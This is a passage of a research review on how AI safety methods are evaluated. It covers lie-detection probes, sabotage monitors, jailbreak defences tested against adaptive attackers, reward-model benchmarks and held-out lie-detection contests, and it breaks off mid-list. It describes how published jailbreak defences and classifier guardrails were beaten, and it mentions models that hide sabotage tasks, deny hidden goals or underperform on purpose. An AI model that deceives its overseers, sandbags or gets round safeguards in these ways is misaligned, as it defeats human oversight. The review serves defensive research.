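In Al Zami and colleagues' test, probes trained on only one dataset averaged 0.732, so variety helped. Hopkins and colleagues found no benefit from combining datasets, and in Moustafa and colleagues' study a mixture of three kinds of lie was never the best training set. The FIBS results are the best on unseen cases, but the studies used different models, detectors and labels, so variety may not be the reason. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that their probes kept improving as the training set grew to 153,000 transcripts, but every training set drew equally from all 28 families, so the improvement came from more examples rather than more kinds.

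The best probes scored slightly higher than the best of the simpler monitors, which read only the agent's actions. The scores were 0.987 and 0.977 on SHADE-Arena, a test of hidden sabotage, and 0.980 and 0.976 on a second test, BashArena. The difference on SHADE-Arena was larger at a strict threshold. With 1% false alarms, the best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged at least 25 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor built on Kimi K3, another large language model. The probes read the agent's activations after a follow-up question about what it had done, and the wording of that question affected some types of probe more than others. When Kimi K3 was the agent, the two most complex types scored at least 0.97 with every question. The simplest type scored up to 0.12 lower when the question was about anything the user had not asked for than when it named a hidden side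 task.

One type of FIBS probe had a median AUROC of 0.908 on denials of a hidden goal, well above the 0.75 that Cooney and colleagues' best probes reached on a similar set of models. But a baseline with no trained probe did just as well, with a median of 0.913. For this baseline, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities of the two possible replies. The probe's high score on these models is therefore not evidence of progress over asking the model.

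The lowest AUROC, 0.63, came from a model trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the model does not believe it has this goal when it is asked without any earlier context. When they put an example of the behaviour earlier in the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. If they are right, many of the lies the probe seemed to miss were honest answers labelled as lies, and the low score was due more to those labels than to the probe.

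## Jailbreak defences tested against attackers who adapt

People who try to jailbreak a chatbot notice when a request fails and try something else. Premise 5, that the inputs do not react to the method, is therefore false for any defence that somebody wants to beat. In many tests of jailbreak defences, researchers still just run existing attacks against the new defence and report the share that succeed.

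### A fixed list of attacks gives a lower bound

Suppose researchers test an old and a new defence with three attacks, A, B and C, on four harmful requests:

| Request | Attacks that beat the old defence | Attacks that beat the new defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A |
| 2 | A, B, C | A, B |
| 3 | none | C |
| 4 | none | none |

A static test averages over all 12 combinations of attack and request, so the attack success rate is 50% for the old defence (6 of 12) and 33% for the new one (4 of 12). An attacker who can try all three attacks on each request gets two of the four requests (50%) past the old defence and three (75%) past the new one. The new defence is therefore 25 points worse against this attacker, despite being 17 points better on the static test. An attacker who has only one try per request and can't tell which attack will work does best to use A every time, which succeeds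 half the time against either defence.

In general, let s(i, a) be 1 if attack a gets request i past the defence and 0 if it does not. Then

static rate = average over requests i and listed attacks a of s(i, a)
adaptive rate = average over requests i of the highest s(i, a) among the attacks the attacker can afford to try

An average of zeros and ones cannot exceed the highest of them, so the static rate can never exceed the adaptive rate if the attacker can run every attack on the list. The static rate is then a lower bound on the risk, but even a static rate of 0% sets no upper bound. If the attacks on the list need access to the model's weights, the static rate could overstate the risk from people who have only a chat window.

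*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommended testing image classifiers with the most effective attack for each image. One reason was to avoid unhelpful results in which one defence is stronger against attack X and another is stronger against attack Y.

Researchers can only estimate the adaptive rate, since they know only the attacks they have found. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) shows how much the choice of attack can matter against the same defence. On Gemma 3, the risk remaining after the defence was 0.57 when the researchers ignored the defence in choosing attacks and 0.87 when they took it into account. On Gemma 4, the figures were 0.48 and 0.64. On Qwen 3.8, both were about 0.04, and with a smaller search budget the attacks chosen with the defence in mind did slightly worse than the others. A failed adaptive attack may therefore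 mean only that the search was too short.

### Twelve published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted its attacks to each defence and used considerable resources to do so. The success rate rose above 90% against most of the defences.

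An undefended model can let through at most 100% of attackers' requests, so a defence that lets through more than 90% is less than 10 percentage points better than no defence. Against attackers as capable as these, nearly all of the reported progress was illusory. The result does not show how well the defences would work against people with less skill or time.

Defences for image classifiers had the same history. An attacker makes small changes to a picture so that the classifier mislabels it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports successful attacks on seven defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past thirteen more, although the developers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks. Developers may be poor at attacking their own defences, even when they know they should test them this way.

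### Why a new test set does not solve the problem

In the earlier cases of distribution shift, the new data did not depend on the method being tested. A hospital's tissue slides are the same whichever classifier is used, so researchers can collect a sample once and test every classifier on it. Jailbreaks are different because attackers adapt them to the defence. If h is the defence, the deployment distribution is D′(h) rather than a fixed D′, and it does not exist until attackers have had a chance to study h.

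No fixed held-out set can replace D′(h), even if researchers keep it hidden from the developers. Holding out a whole dataset does not help either, because the people who wrote its attacks had not seen the defence. Attacks tuned to one defence are also a poor test of another. If researchers tune attacks against defence A and run them on both A and B, B will tend to look stronger even if attacks tuned to B would beat it just as easily.

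Adding more random test items does little to reveal rare faults. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an attacker looks for such faults on purpose and may need only one.

### What an attacker can afford

A test that gives the attacker unlimited resources can make almost any defence look worthless, because even a tiny chance of success on each attempt adds up over many attempts. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask developers for a *threat model*, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, they argue, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivial to refute.

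Researchers studying attacks on image models could limit how much the attacker changed the image, for example by allowing each pixel to change by at most 8/255 of its range. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that jailbreaks have no such natural limit, because a harmful reply is a failure whatever the prompt looks like. Researchers have to limit the attacker's queries, hours or computing power instead. Rando, Zhang and colleagues add that even the simpler image problem remains largely unsolved.

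The number of queries an attacker can make is enough to change the result completely. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) tested guardrails that consist of a language model with a chosen prompt. With one standard way of choosing the prompt, at least one harmful query got through in 80% of cases when the attacker had 40 tries. If tries were independent, a guardrail that missed 4% of single queries would have the same failure rate. The paper's own method stayed at or below 7% for up to 100 tries, but the method's mathematical guarantee doesn't cover repeated queries, so a different attack could succeed more often.

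Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons use attack success rates that are not comparable. One remedy is to give every attack the same number of queries, as *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) does within each category of attack. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, object that tests with a fixed number of queries usually ignore differences in the resources each query requires. Researchers in classical security consider whether a realistic attacker could feasibly break a system, not only whether breaking it is possible, so a defence that makes attacks require a lot of resources can be valuable even if attacks remain possible.

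Ehghaghi and colleagues measured how much computation three attacks needed before they succeeded on half of 200 harmful requests, with at most ten queries per request. These are some of the results, in trillions of operations per request:

| Model | Cheapest attack | Second attack | Most expensive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 8.2 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 22.8 | 38.9 | 399.7 |
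| Qwen3-4B | 21.2 | 31.3 | not reached |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 24.5 | 44.8 | 189.0 |

The larger Qwen2.5 model made the most expensive attack 20 times as costly, but a sensible attacker would switch to the cheapest, whose cost rose only 2.8 times. For an attacker who likewise chooses the cheapest attack, the extra safety training on Qwen3-4B raised the cost by just 16%. After ten queries, the training had lowered the success rate of the second attack from 98% to 75% but raised that of the most expensive one from 36% to 67%. A developer who tested only one of these two attacks could conclude that the training worked or that it did harm, depending on which attack they tested.

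Whether it matters that a defence makes an attack use more compute also depends on how much the attack used before. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues that a defence is no more robust if an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. The attack in the table that uses the least compute is similarly fast. It took at most about an hour on one graphics processor to run on all 200 requests, or 18 seconds per request.

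Some increases have been much larger. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). A *universal jailbreak* is a single strategy that works on most harmful requests in a field. For requests about biological misuse, finding one took an expert 10 minutes on one model and more than 7 hours on another released six months later. That is real progress when measured by the effort an attack takes, although the institute found other kinds of harmful request much easier to get through.

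The 10-minute figure also shows a weakness of measuring a defence by the hours it takes to break. The expert was quick because the vulnerability, found by someone else, was already public. If the 7-hour jailbreak became public, the next attacker might need only minutes.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose a way to turn red-team hours into an estimate of risk:

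1. Members of a red team try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many each person obtains over time.
2. The developer uses these records to estimate how much longer a harmful project would take because of the safeguards.
3. Experts estimate how much time would-be attackers are willing to spend.
4. The developer combines the two to estimate how many attempts would still succeed.

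Suppose a novice could finish a harmful project in 50 hours with an unguarded assistant, and evading the safeguards adds 100 hours. If 30% of would-be attackers would spend 50 hours but only 5% would spend 150, the safeguards prevent five out of six attempts. This estimate is only as accurate as the experts' guesses about how much time attackers would spend, and the red team has to be at least as capable as the attackers. Clymer and colleagues also want red-teaming to continue after release, so that the developer can respond when a new jailbreak reduces the time needed to evade the safeguards.

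### Testing Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on human attempts to beat a defence. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* are guardrail models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs, and it trains them on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what to allow. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post about the same work, describe three main tests:

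| Version | Test | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Bounty programme, 183 active participants | about 4,720 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Deployable version | Fixed set of generated attacks | none by human attackers | Success rate of 4.4%, against 86% without classifiers |
| Public demo | 339 participants | about 3,700 hours | One universal jailbreak |

In the first test, participants could earn up to $15,000 for getting answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of the 113 reports answered all ten with even half the detail of an unguarded model. The estimate of 4,720 hours has a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. One further report seemed to succeed, but it relied on a fault that let through up to 128 tokens after a classifier had flagged the reply. Sharma and colleagues reasonably did not blame the classifiers, but a real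 attacker would still have obtained the information.

The prototype was also impractical because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The deployable version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%, but the evidence for its robustness came from a static test. No single type of attack in that test got answers to all ten questions, which Sharma and colleagues took as a sign that this version also protected against universal jailbreaks.

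Like the deployable version, the public demo in February 2025 covered chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight of its questions in the first five days. Four participants did over the next two, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total. Attacking the demo was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants when they had succeeded and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week. Even so, participants who could adapt found jailbreaks within a week that the fixed set had missed.

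Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, criticised the focus on universal jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that answers only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues argue that a complicated weapons project needs reliable answers at many steps. An attacker with a 60% chance of success at each of ten independent steps would complete all ten only 0.6% of the time. But real attackers can retry a failed step or look up the answer elsewhere, so the results should also include partial success.

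Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, do count partial successes. They call a jailbreak a high-risk vulnerability if it answers more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. They compared four systems:

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
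|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system uses a linear probe to screen all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours attacking it without finding a universal jailbreak. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours. Anthropic reports that the system uses about 1% of the computing needed to run the chatbot, compared with 23.7% for the first deployable version.

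The evidence that the final system is the most robust is weaker. If it were as vulnerable as the two-classifier system, attackers would find an average of 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none nearly half the time. Even if it were as vulnerable as the previous generation, a result this good would occur about 12% of the time. These calculations treat attempts as independent, which they are not, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The systems also protected different versions of Claude, and the bounty rules and questions changed partway through.

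The bounty results also depended on who took part. No participant found a jailbreak that got the two-classifier system to answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that system, using substantial effort and automated tools. Like a static test, a red-teaming exercise gives only a lower bound on risk, though usually a much tighter one. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests giving the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences or a version with looser thresholds, to compensate for the greater effort of real attackers.

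## Reward models that score well and train poorly

Premise 6, that using a method does not change the inputs it receives, is false for the main use of reward models, which is to find or produce high-scoring replies. This search turns up replies that the reward model scores too highly, much as an adaptive attacker would.

### From preference pairs to a benchmark score

To build a reward model, developers collect pairs of replies to the same prompt, and people or another model mark the better reply in each pair. The reward model gives every reply a score r, and a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into a probability:

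probability that A is preferred to B = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability that A is preferred is 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the marked preferences as probable as possible.

RewardBench tests reward models on 2,985 pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. A model gets the same credit whether it scores the preferred reply slightly higher or much higher, and each pair counts the same regardless of how often a chatbot would write such replies.

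### Searching for the highest score

Best-of-N selection keeps the highest-scoring of N replies. In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the *policy*. It writes replies, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The most common algorithm in the studies below is proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

Suppose 1 reply in 100 contains a flaw, such as an invented quotation, that the reward model always rates above everything else. The chance that the selected reply has the flaw is 1 − 0.99^N:

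| Replies to choose from | Chance that the selected reply is flawed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% |

This error barely lowers the benchmark score. Only about 2% of random pairs contain exactly one flawed reply, so a reward model that misranks only those pairs is 98% accurate. A second model that misranks 10% of pairs, all of them pairs of about equally good replies, scores 90% but is far better for choosing the best of 100 replies. Reinforcement learning with the first model can do even more damage, because it can teach the policy to put the flaw in nearly every reply.

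### Over-optimisation

Too much selection can make replies worse while their scores keep rising, which researchers call *over-optimisation*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this without paying for human labels. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. It labelled 100,000 pairs, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models, the largest with 3 billion parameters. They then selected replies, or trained a language model, for a high score from one of the smaller models and scored the resulting replies with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and later fell.

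They measured the amount of optimisation by the *KL divergence*, which describes how far the distribution of replies has moved from that of the starting model. For best-of-N it is log N − (N − 1)/N. If d is its square root, the gold score changes by

gain = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gain is 0.83 at N = 10, peaks at 1.00 near N = 147 and drops to 0.66 at N = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results up to N = 1,000 and then confirmed it with tests up to 60,000.

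More preference data raises the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied a simplified model in which the quality of replies follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They proved that no method can gain more than

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of labelled comparisons and p is the share of all possible replies that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this limit and may do harm. Since K is roughly log N − 1 for best-of-N, twice as many comparisons support a choice among about twice as many replies. The researchers then trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and a curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. A developer therefore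 needs to know how much optimisation a reward model can take, and an accuracy score does not include that information.

### Accuracy and policy regret

*Policy regret* is the reward a developer loses by training on an imperfect reward model. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, define it as

regret = (best achievable − achieved) / (best achievable − worst achievable)

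Each term is an average true reward, and the comparison covers only policies within the same KL divergence of the starting model. A regret of 0 is the best possible and 1 is the worst. Nobody can find the best achievable policy in practice, so the researchers trained one policy on the true reward and another on the imperfect one, using the same settings, and compared their gains. If the starting policy has an average true reward of 2, the policy trained on the true reward reaches 6, and the policy trained on the imperfect reward reaches 5, training on the imperfect reward achieves 75% of the gain from training on the true one.

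Wen and colleagues made ten reward models from Llama-3-8B by flipping different shares of the training labels. Each served in turn as the true reward, with the other nine as imperfect versions of it, giving 90 combinations. The rank correlation between accuracy on RewardBench and the share of the gain delivered was 0.753 for best-of-N and 0.610 for PPO. Higher accuracy usually helped, but reward models with similar accuracy often gave quite different results. The 90 combinations come from just ten reward models that differ only in their training labels, so the correlation could be lower among reward models from different developers.

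The kind of error matters as well as the number of errors. Suppose a reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. If the noise varies as much as the true reward, the reward model ranks 75% of pairs correctly, and half of any increase in its score is an increase in true reward. Gao and colleagues showed that with this kind of noise, selecting harder for the score never lowers the true reward. The falls in their experiments must therefore have another cause, such as a flaw that the reward model consistently overrates. Wen and colleagues saw both patterns in best-of-N selection. When one reward model stood in for the true reward, the true score hardly fell for any of the others, but when a different one did, it fell for nearly all of them, even at similar levels of accuracy.

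### When higher scores went with worse results

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) tested nine popular reward models by having users vote on language models trained with them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 16 replies to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model selected a preferred and a rejected reply. The researchers then trained a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's selections and collected 12,190 votes on the copies in Chatbot Arena.

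The copy trained with Athene-RM-70B scored 1216, against 1178 for Llama without the extra training. Four of the nine copies scored slightly lower than the original Llama, but within the margin of error of about 10 points. One of these four was trained with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, by far the largest of the reward models. Across the nine reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after training.

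Nine reward models are very few for such a claim, because a correlation across nine points has to be stronger than about ±0.67 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Frick and colleagues also picked mostly high scorers, and a correlation within a narrow range of scores can differ greatly from the one across all reward models. They trained only one language model, and several of the team had helped build the two Athene reward models that came first and second.

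They trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of pairs and does not score new replies as the policy changes. This may hide some of the over-optimisation that PPO would produce, although *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also reports over-optimisation with methods of this type.

Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the votes better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. This makes sense if training exploits any weakness in the reward model. But they compared many metrics on the same nine reward models, so the best correlation is probably too high, just as the best score among many versions of a detector is too high.

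In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models train better language models than highly accurate ones. They used reward models saved at different stages of training to train three sizes of T5, an older Google language model, and measured the relevance, factuality and completeness of its answers. The moderately accurate reward models produced the best results.

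This is weak evidence of a general rule. All the results come from one question-answering dataset and one design of reward model. Even the most accurate reward models were right only 69% to 77% of the time, depending on the task, so the study provides little evidence about highly accurate ones. The final scores came from other reward models with accuracies of 70% to 78%, so a policy could lose points for being better in ways those models didn't detect. A reward model of middling accuracy is also likely to come first by chance. If accuracy made no difference, one of the middle eight of ten reward models would come first 80% of the time.

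### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to *RewardBench*, with 1,865 prompts. About 70% are unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots, and the researchers checked that none overlapped with 20 common benchmarks. In most of the test, the reward model has to pick the one correct reply out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Another part tests whether the model treats equally good answers alike, such as "red" and "green" when the user asks for a colour of the rainbow.

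Reward models score about 20 points lower on the second version of RewardBench than on the first. The new format is harder in itself, so the drop does not show that the old scores were inflated. A reward model that picks the right reply in 90% of pairwise comparisons would, if its errors were independent, rank the right reply above three wrong ones only 73% of the time. Malik and colleagues also found that scores on the two versions agree less for publicly released reward models than for models they trained themselves. This is better evidence of a problem, and they suggest that developers may have tuned the released models to the first version. In Skywork's case, at least, overlap between the training data and RewardBench did not explain the high score.

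The new benchmark predicts best-of-N well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 replies to questions from seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills, and the correlation with RewardBench 2 scores was 0.87. PPO was a different matter. They used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, a language model that averaged 54.1 on their tests before PPO. These are some of the results:

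| Starting point of the reward model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-N | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 8B RL | Skywork and Tulu | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, bad on purpose | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

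The top scorer led the fifth reward model in the table by 23 points on the benchmark and by 8 in best-of-N, but trailed it by 6 after PPO. The top scorer is therefore better for selecting replies, but its benchmark lead is illusory for training Tulu.

Across all 17 reward models, the benchmark score and the PPO result correlate at 0.72. Without the three that Malik and colleagues made bad on purpose, the correlation is −0.72. The benchmark can therefore identify a terrible reward model, but among the rest, higher scorers tended to do worse in PPO. The main reason is a mismatch with the policy. Some of the high scorers started from Llama Instruct, a different descendant of Tulu's base model, and others learned only from Skywork's data, while the PPO prompts came from Tulu's. The other nine reward models matched the policy in both respects, and their PPO results all fell between 59.5 and 60.7,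 even though their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7. A similar mismatch could explain the negative correlation that Frick and colleagues found, since their reward models came from several model families.

Malik and colleagues advise developers to reuse the data and training settings of a high-scoring reward model, rather than the finished model, and to train a reward model that starts from their own language model. For best-of-N, however, they consider the benchmark a reasonable guide for choosing a finished reward model. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate more strongly with both best-of-N and PPO performance than other benchmarks' scores do.

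### What makes a reward model a good teacher

Over-optimisation, in which a policy improves and then collapses, does not easily explain why the Llama-based reward models did so badly. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each PPO run, so a score of 54.5 means that the policy hardly improved at any checkpoint.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) offers another explanation, which is that an accurate reward model can teach slowly if it gives the policy's replies nearly equal scores. In a simple model of reinforcement learning, the push that training gives each reply is

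push = probability of the reply × (its score − the policy's average score)

Suppose a policy writes a good and a bad reply equally often. A reward model that scores them 1 and 0 produces a gradient of 0.25 toward the good reply. One that scores them 0.51 and 0.50 produces a gradient of 0.0025, so learning starts 100 times more slowly, although both rank the pair correctly. Multiplying the second model's scores by 100 would solve the problem here. Rescaling would help less if a reward model gave clearly different scores to the benchmark's replies, which come from 20 language models, but nearly identical scores to one policy's replies. That might be why the match between reward model and policy matters so much.

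Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, use the same formula to show that some errors do no harm and others help. Suppose the true rewards are 1 for the best reply, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for bad ones, and that a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre reply −1 as well:

| Reply | Starting probability | Push with true rewards | Push with the error |
|---|---|---|---|
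| Best | 1% | 0.016 | 0.020 |
| Mediocre | 20% | 0.284 | −0.004 |
| Bad | 79% | −0.300 | −0.016 |

With the true rewards, training pushes the policy toward the mediocre reply 17 times as strongly as toward the best one, because the policy writes the mediocre reply more often. The policy may then settle on the mediocre reply and stay there for a very long time. The error prevents this. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large, but only for a simplified policy with a single prompt. An error also does little harm if the policy almost never writes the reply, or if the wrong score is still below the policy's average. An accuracy score penalizes all these errors equally.

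They tested this idea by training four small language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model as the true reward. They compared ordinary accuracy with a version that does not count a misranked pair as an error if the rejected reply scores below the policy's average. The new version usually predicted the results of training better, but no version of accuracy had a correlation above 0.4 with those results, and some correlations were negative. The four language models had between 1 and 3 billion parameters, so larger ones might behave differently.

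### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Some newer reward models are language models that write out their reasons before choosing a reply, which lets researchers check whether a correct verdict rests on a shortcut. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two of them, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, which scored 88.5% and 87.9% on RewardBench 2 and were equally close on two other benchmarks. When each was used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, the rewards rose in both cases, but the policy's scores on other tests improved with Qwen3-14B and dropped sharply with RRM-32B.

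The reasons differed much more than the verdicts. Gemini 3 Pro compared the reasons with reference explanations and judged them unsound in 36.7% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts on RewardBench 2 and in 20.1% of Qwen3-14B's. In one example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and the reward model correctly prefers the kinder reply, but only because it has bullet points. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn to write more bullet points without becoming kinder.

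Lai and colleagues report that ordinary accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.382 with training results, compared with 0.924 for a score that requires both the verdict and the reasons to be right. Much of this difference seems to depend on one reward model, RRM-32B. Without it, the correlations across the other six models are 0.66 and 0.81, respectively. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations, and two of the six models had been trained specifically to give better reasons. Checking the reasons looks useful, but the evidence that it predicts training results almost perfectly is weak.

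Longer replies are another easy way to earn a higher score. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes training the same policy with reward models of different sizes. With the 7-billion-parameter model, rewards tended to rise because the replies got longer, whereas the 72-billion-parameter model kept reply length much more stable and gave the best results on a test of conversation. Reward models with higher RewardBench scores did not always lead to better results on that test.

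### Scores on the safety subset

RewardBench 2 has a separate safety score, based on 450 prompts that test whether a reward model scores the right reply to a potentially harmful request above the wrong ones. If a user asks for instructions to build a homemade tattoo gun, the correct reply is the refusal. Malik and colleagues left out categories that developers disagree on how to handle, such as subjective questions, and checked every item by hand.

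The leading reward models are hard to tell apart on this subset. The 21 models in the paper's main table score between 88.1% and 96.9%, compared with 35.0% to 66.3% on following precise instructions. At 95% accuracy, a model's score on 450 items has a standard error of about one percentage point, so many of the differences near the top could be due to chance.

It is also unclear whether a higher safety score leads to a safer chatbot. The 0.87 correlation for best-of-N is based on seven tests, none of which measures safety. In the PPO runs, a reward model with a safety score of 88.0% produced a policy with a final average of 57.0, while one with a score of 75.3% produced the policy with the highest average, 60.7. But those averages cover many skills, so they do not show which policy handles harmful requests better.

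Wen and colleagues come closest to testing the link. Accuracy on RewardBench's safety prompts correlated with results on safety prompts at 0.687 for best-of-N and 0.533 for PPO. Accuracy on difficult chat prompts predicted the same results about equally well, at 0.705 and 0.521, so the safety subset added little information specific to safety. These experiments also used a reward model in place of human judgement. A more direct test would train the same chatbot with reward models that differ mainly in their safety scores, then have people judge how each version responds to harmful requests and to harmless ones that look similar.

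## Test designs that keep data out of developers' reach

Developers can tune a method only to data they can read or query, so some benchmark organisers keep part of their data secret. What a secret test can reveal depends on how it differs from the data developers already have.

### What to hold out, and who holds it

| Held out | Example | Premise it checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
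| Items | A secret part of one dataset | 1 (fair estimate on D) | Shortcuts that work throughout the source |
| Whole datasets | Leave-one-dataset-out | 2 (no dataset marks) and part of 4 | Shortcuts that several datasets share |
| Kinds of case | Half of the types of lie | 4 (cases elsewhere are of the same kind) | Kinds that nobody thought to include |
| Time periods | Prompts written after training ended | 1, and gradual changes under 4 | Flaws that persist in the sources or labelling rules |
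| Attackers | People paid to beat this defence | 5 (inputs do not react) | Attackers with more skill or time |

None of these designs checks premise 3, that the labels measure the right property, because hidden items can be wrongly labelled too. Checking it requires a second set of labels made in a different way. The designs cannot check premise 6 either, because nobody can collect the replies that a reward model will encourage until somebody has trained a chatbot with it.

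Developers who keep their own test set can look at it whenever a result disappoints them. If contest organisers publish the test inputs and hide only the labels, a team can still label the inputs by hand. *HalluScoring 2026* (2026), a hallucination-detection contest, hid both the inputs and the labels. Teams submitted their detectors as notebooks, and the organisers ran them on the hidden test sets.

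Hidden items often add little to developers' own careful testing when they come from the same source as the public items. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026) describes a team that won four subtasks of a contest on harmful German social media posts. Over 24 results, the team's internal estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the hidden scores and differed from them by 3.3 points on average. Pooling the four subtasks inflates that correlation, because subtasks that are harder in internal tests are usually harder in the hidden test too. Within one subtask, the correlation was −0.61. The versions that had the best internal estimates in that subtask caught rare classes in cross-validation but missed them in the hidden test.

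### Aletheia's Quest

Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* sets out the rules of a July 2026 lie-detection contest that went further by hiding whole datasets and kinds of lie. Nine independent teams built the datasets in advance, and the final ranking used each detector's average AUROC over all ten held-out sets. Cadenza Labs, whose researchers helped create Liars' Bench, told the dataset builders to go beyond the scenarios in that benchmark.

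Nineteen teams submitted detectors. During the contest, teams could test their detectors on two validation datasets, Iris and Notus, but could not read the data. They could submit every 30 minutes and see their scores on a leaderboard. In the black-box track, a detector had access to the conversation and could query the suspect model and a small judge model, Qwen 3.5 9B. In the white-box track, it could also use the suspect model's activations.

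EleutherAI, a research group that led both leaderboards for most of the month, published the scores of the contest's baselines next to its own. These are AUROCs averaged over three families of suspect model:

| Detector | Track | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | Black-box | 0.961 | 0.556 |
| Unrelated questions | Black-box | 0.587 | 0.548 |
| Mean probe | White-box | 0.746 | 0.543 |
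| Follow-up probe | White-box | 0.740 | 0.523 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | White-box | 0.561 | 0.569 |
| EleutherAI | Black-box | 0.966 | 0.885 |
| EleutherAI | White-box | 0.987 | 0.903 |

The prompted judge beat the mean probe by 0.215 on Iris but by only 0.013 on Notus, where it scored below the Did-You-Lie probe. If the contest had used only Iris, a simple judge would have looked far better than any probe.

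EleutherAI got much more out of the same judge by dividing its work into steps:

1. Hide the suspect's last reply and have the judge answer the user's question itself.
2. Show the judge the reply and have it list the factual claims, leaving out hedges and character.
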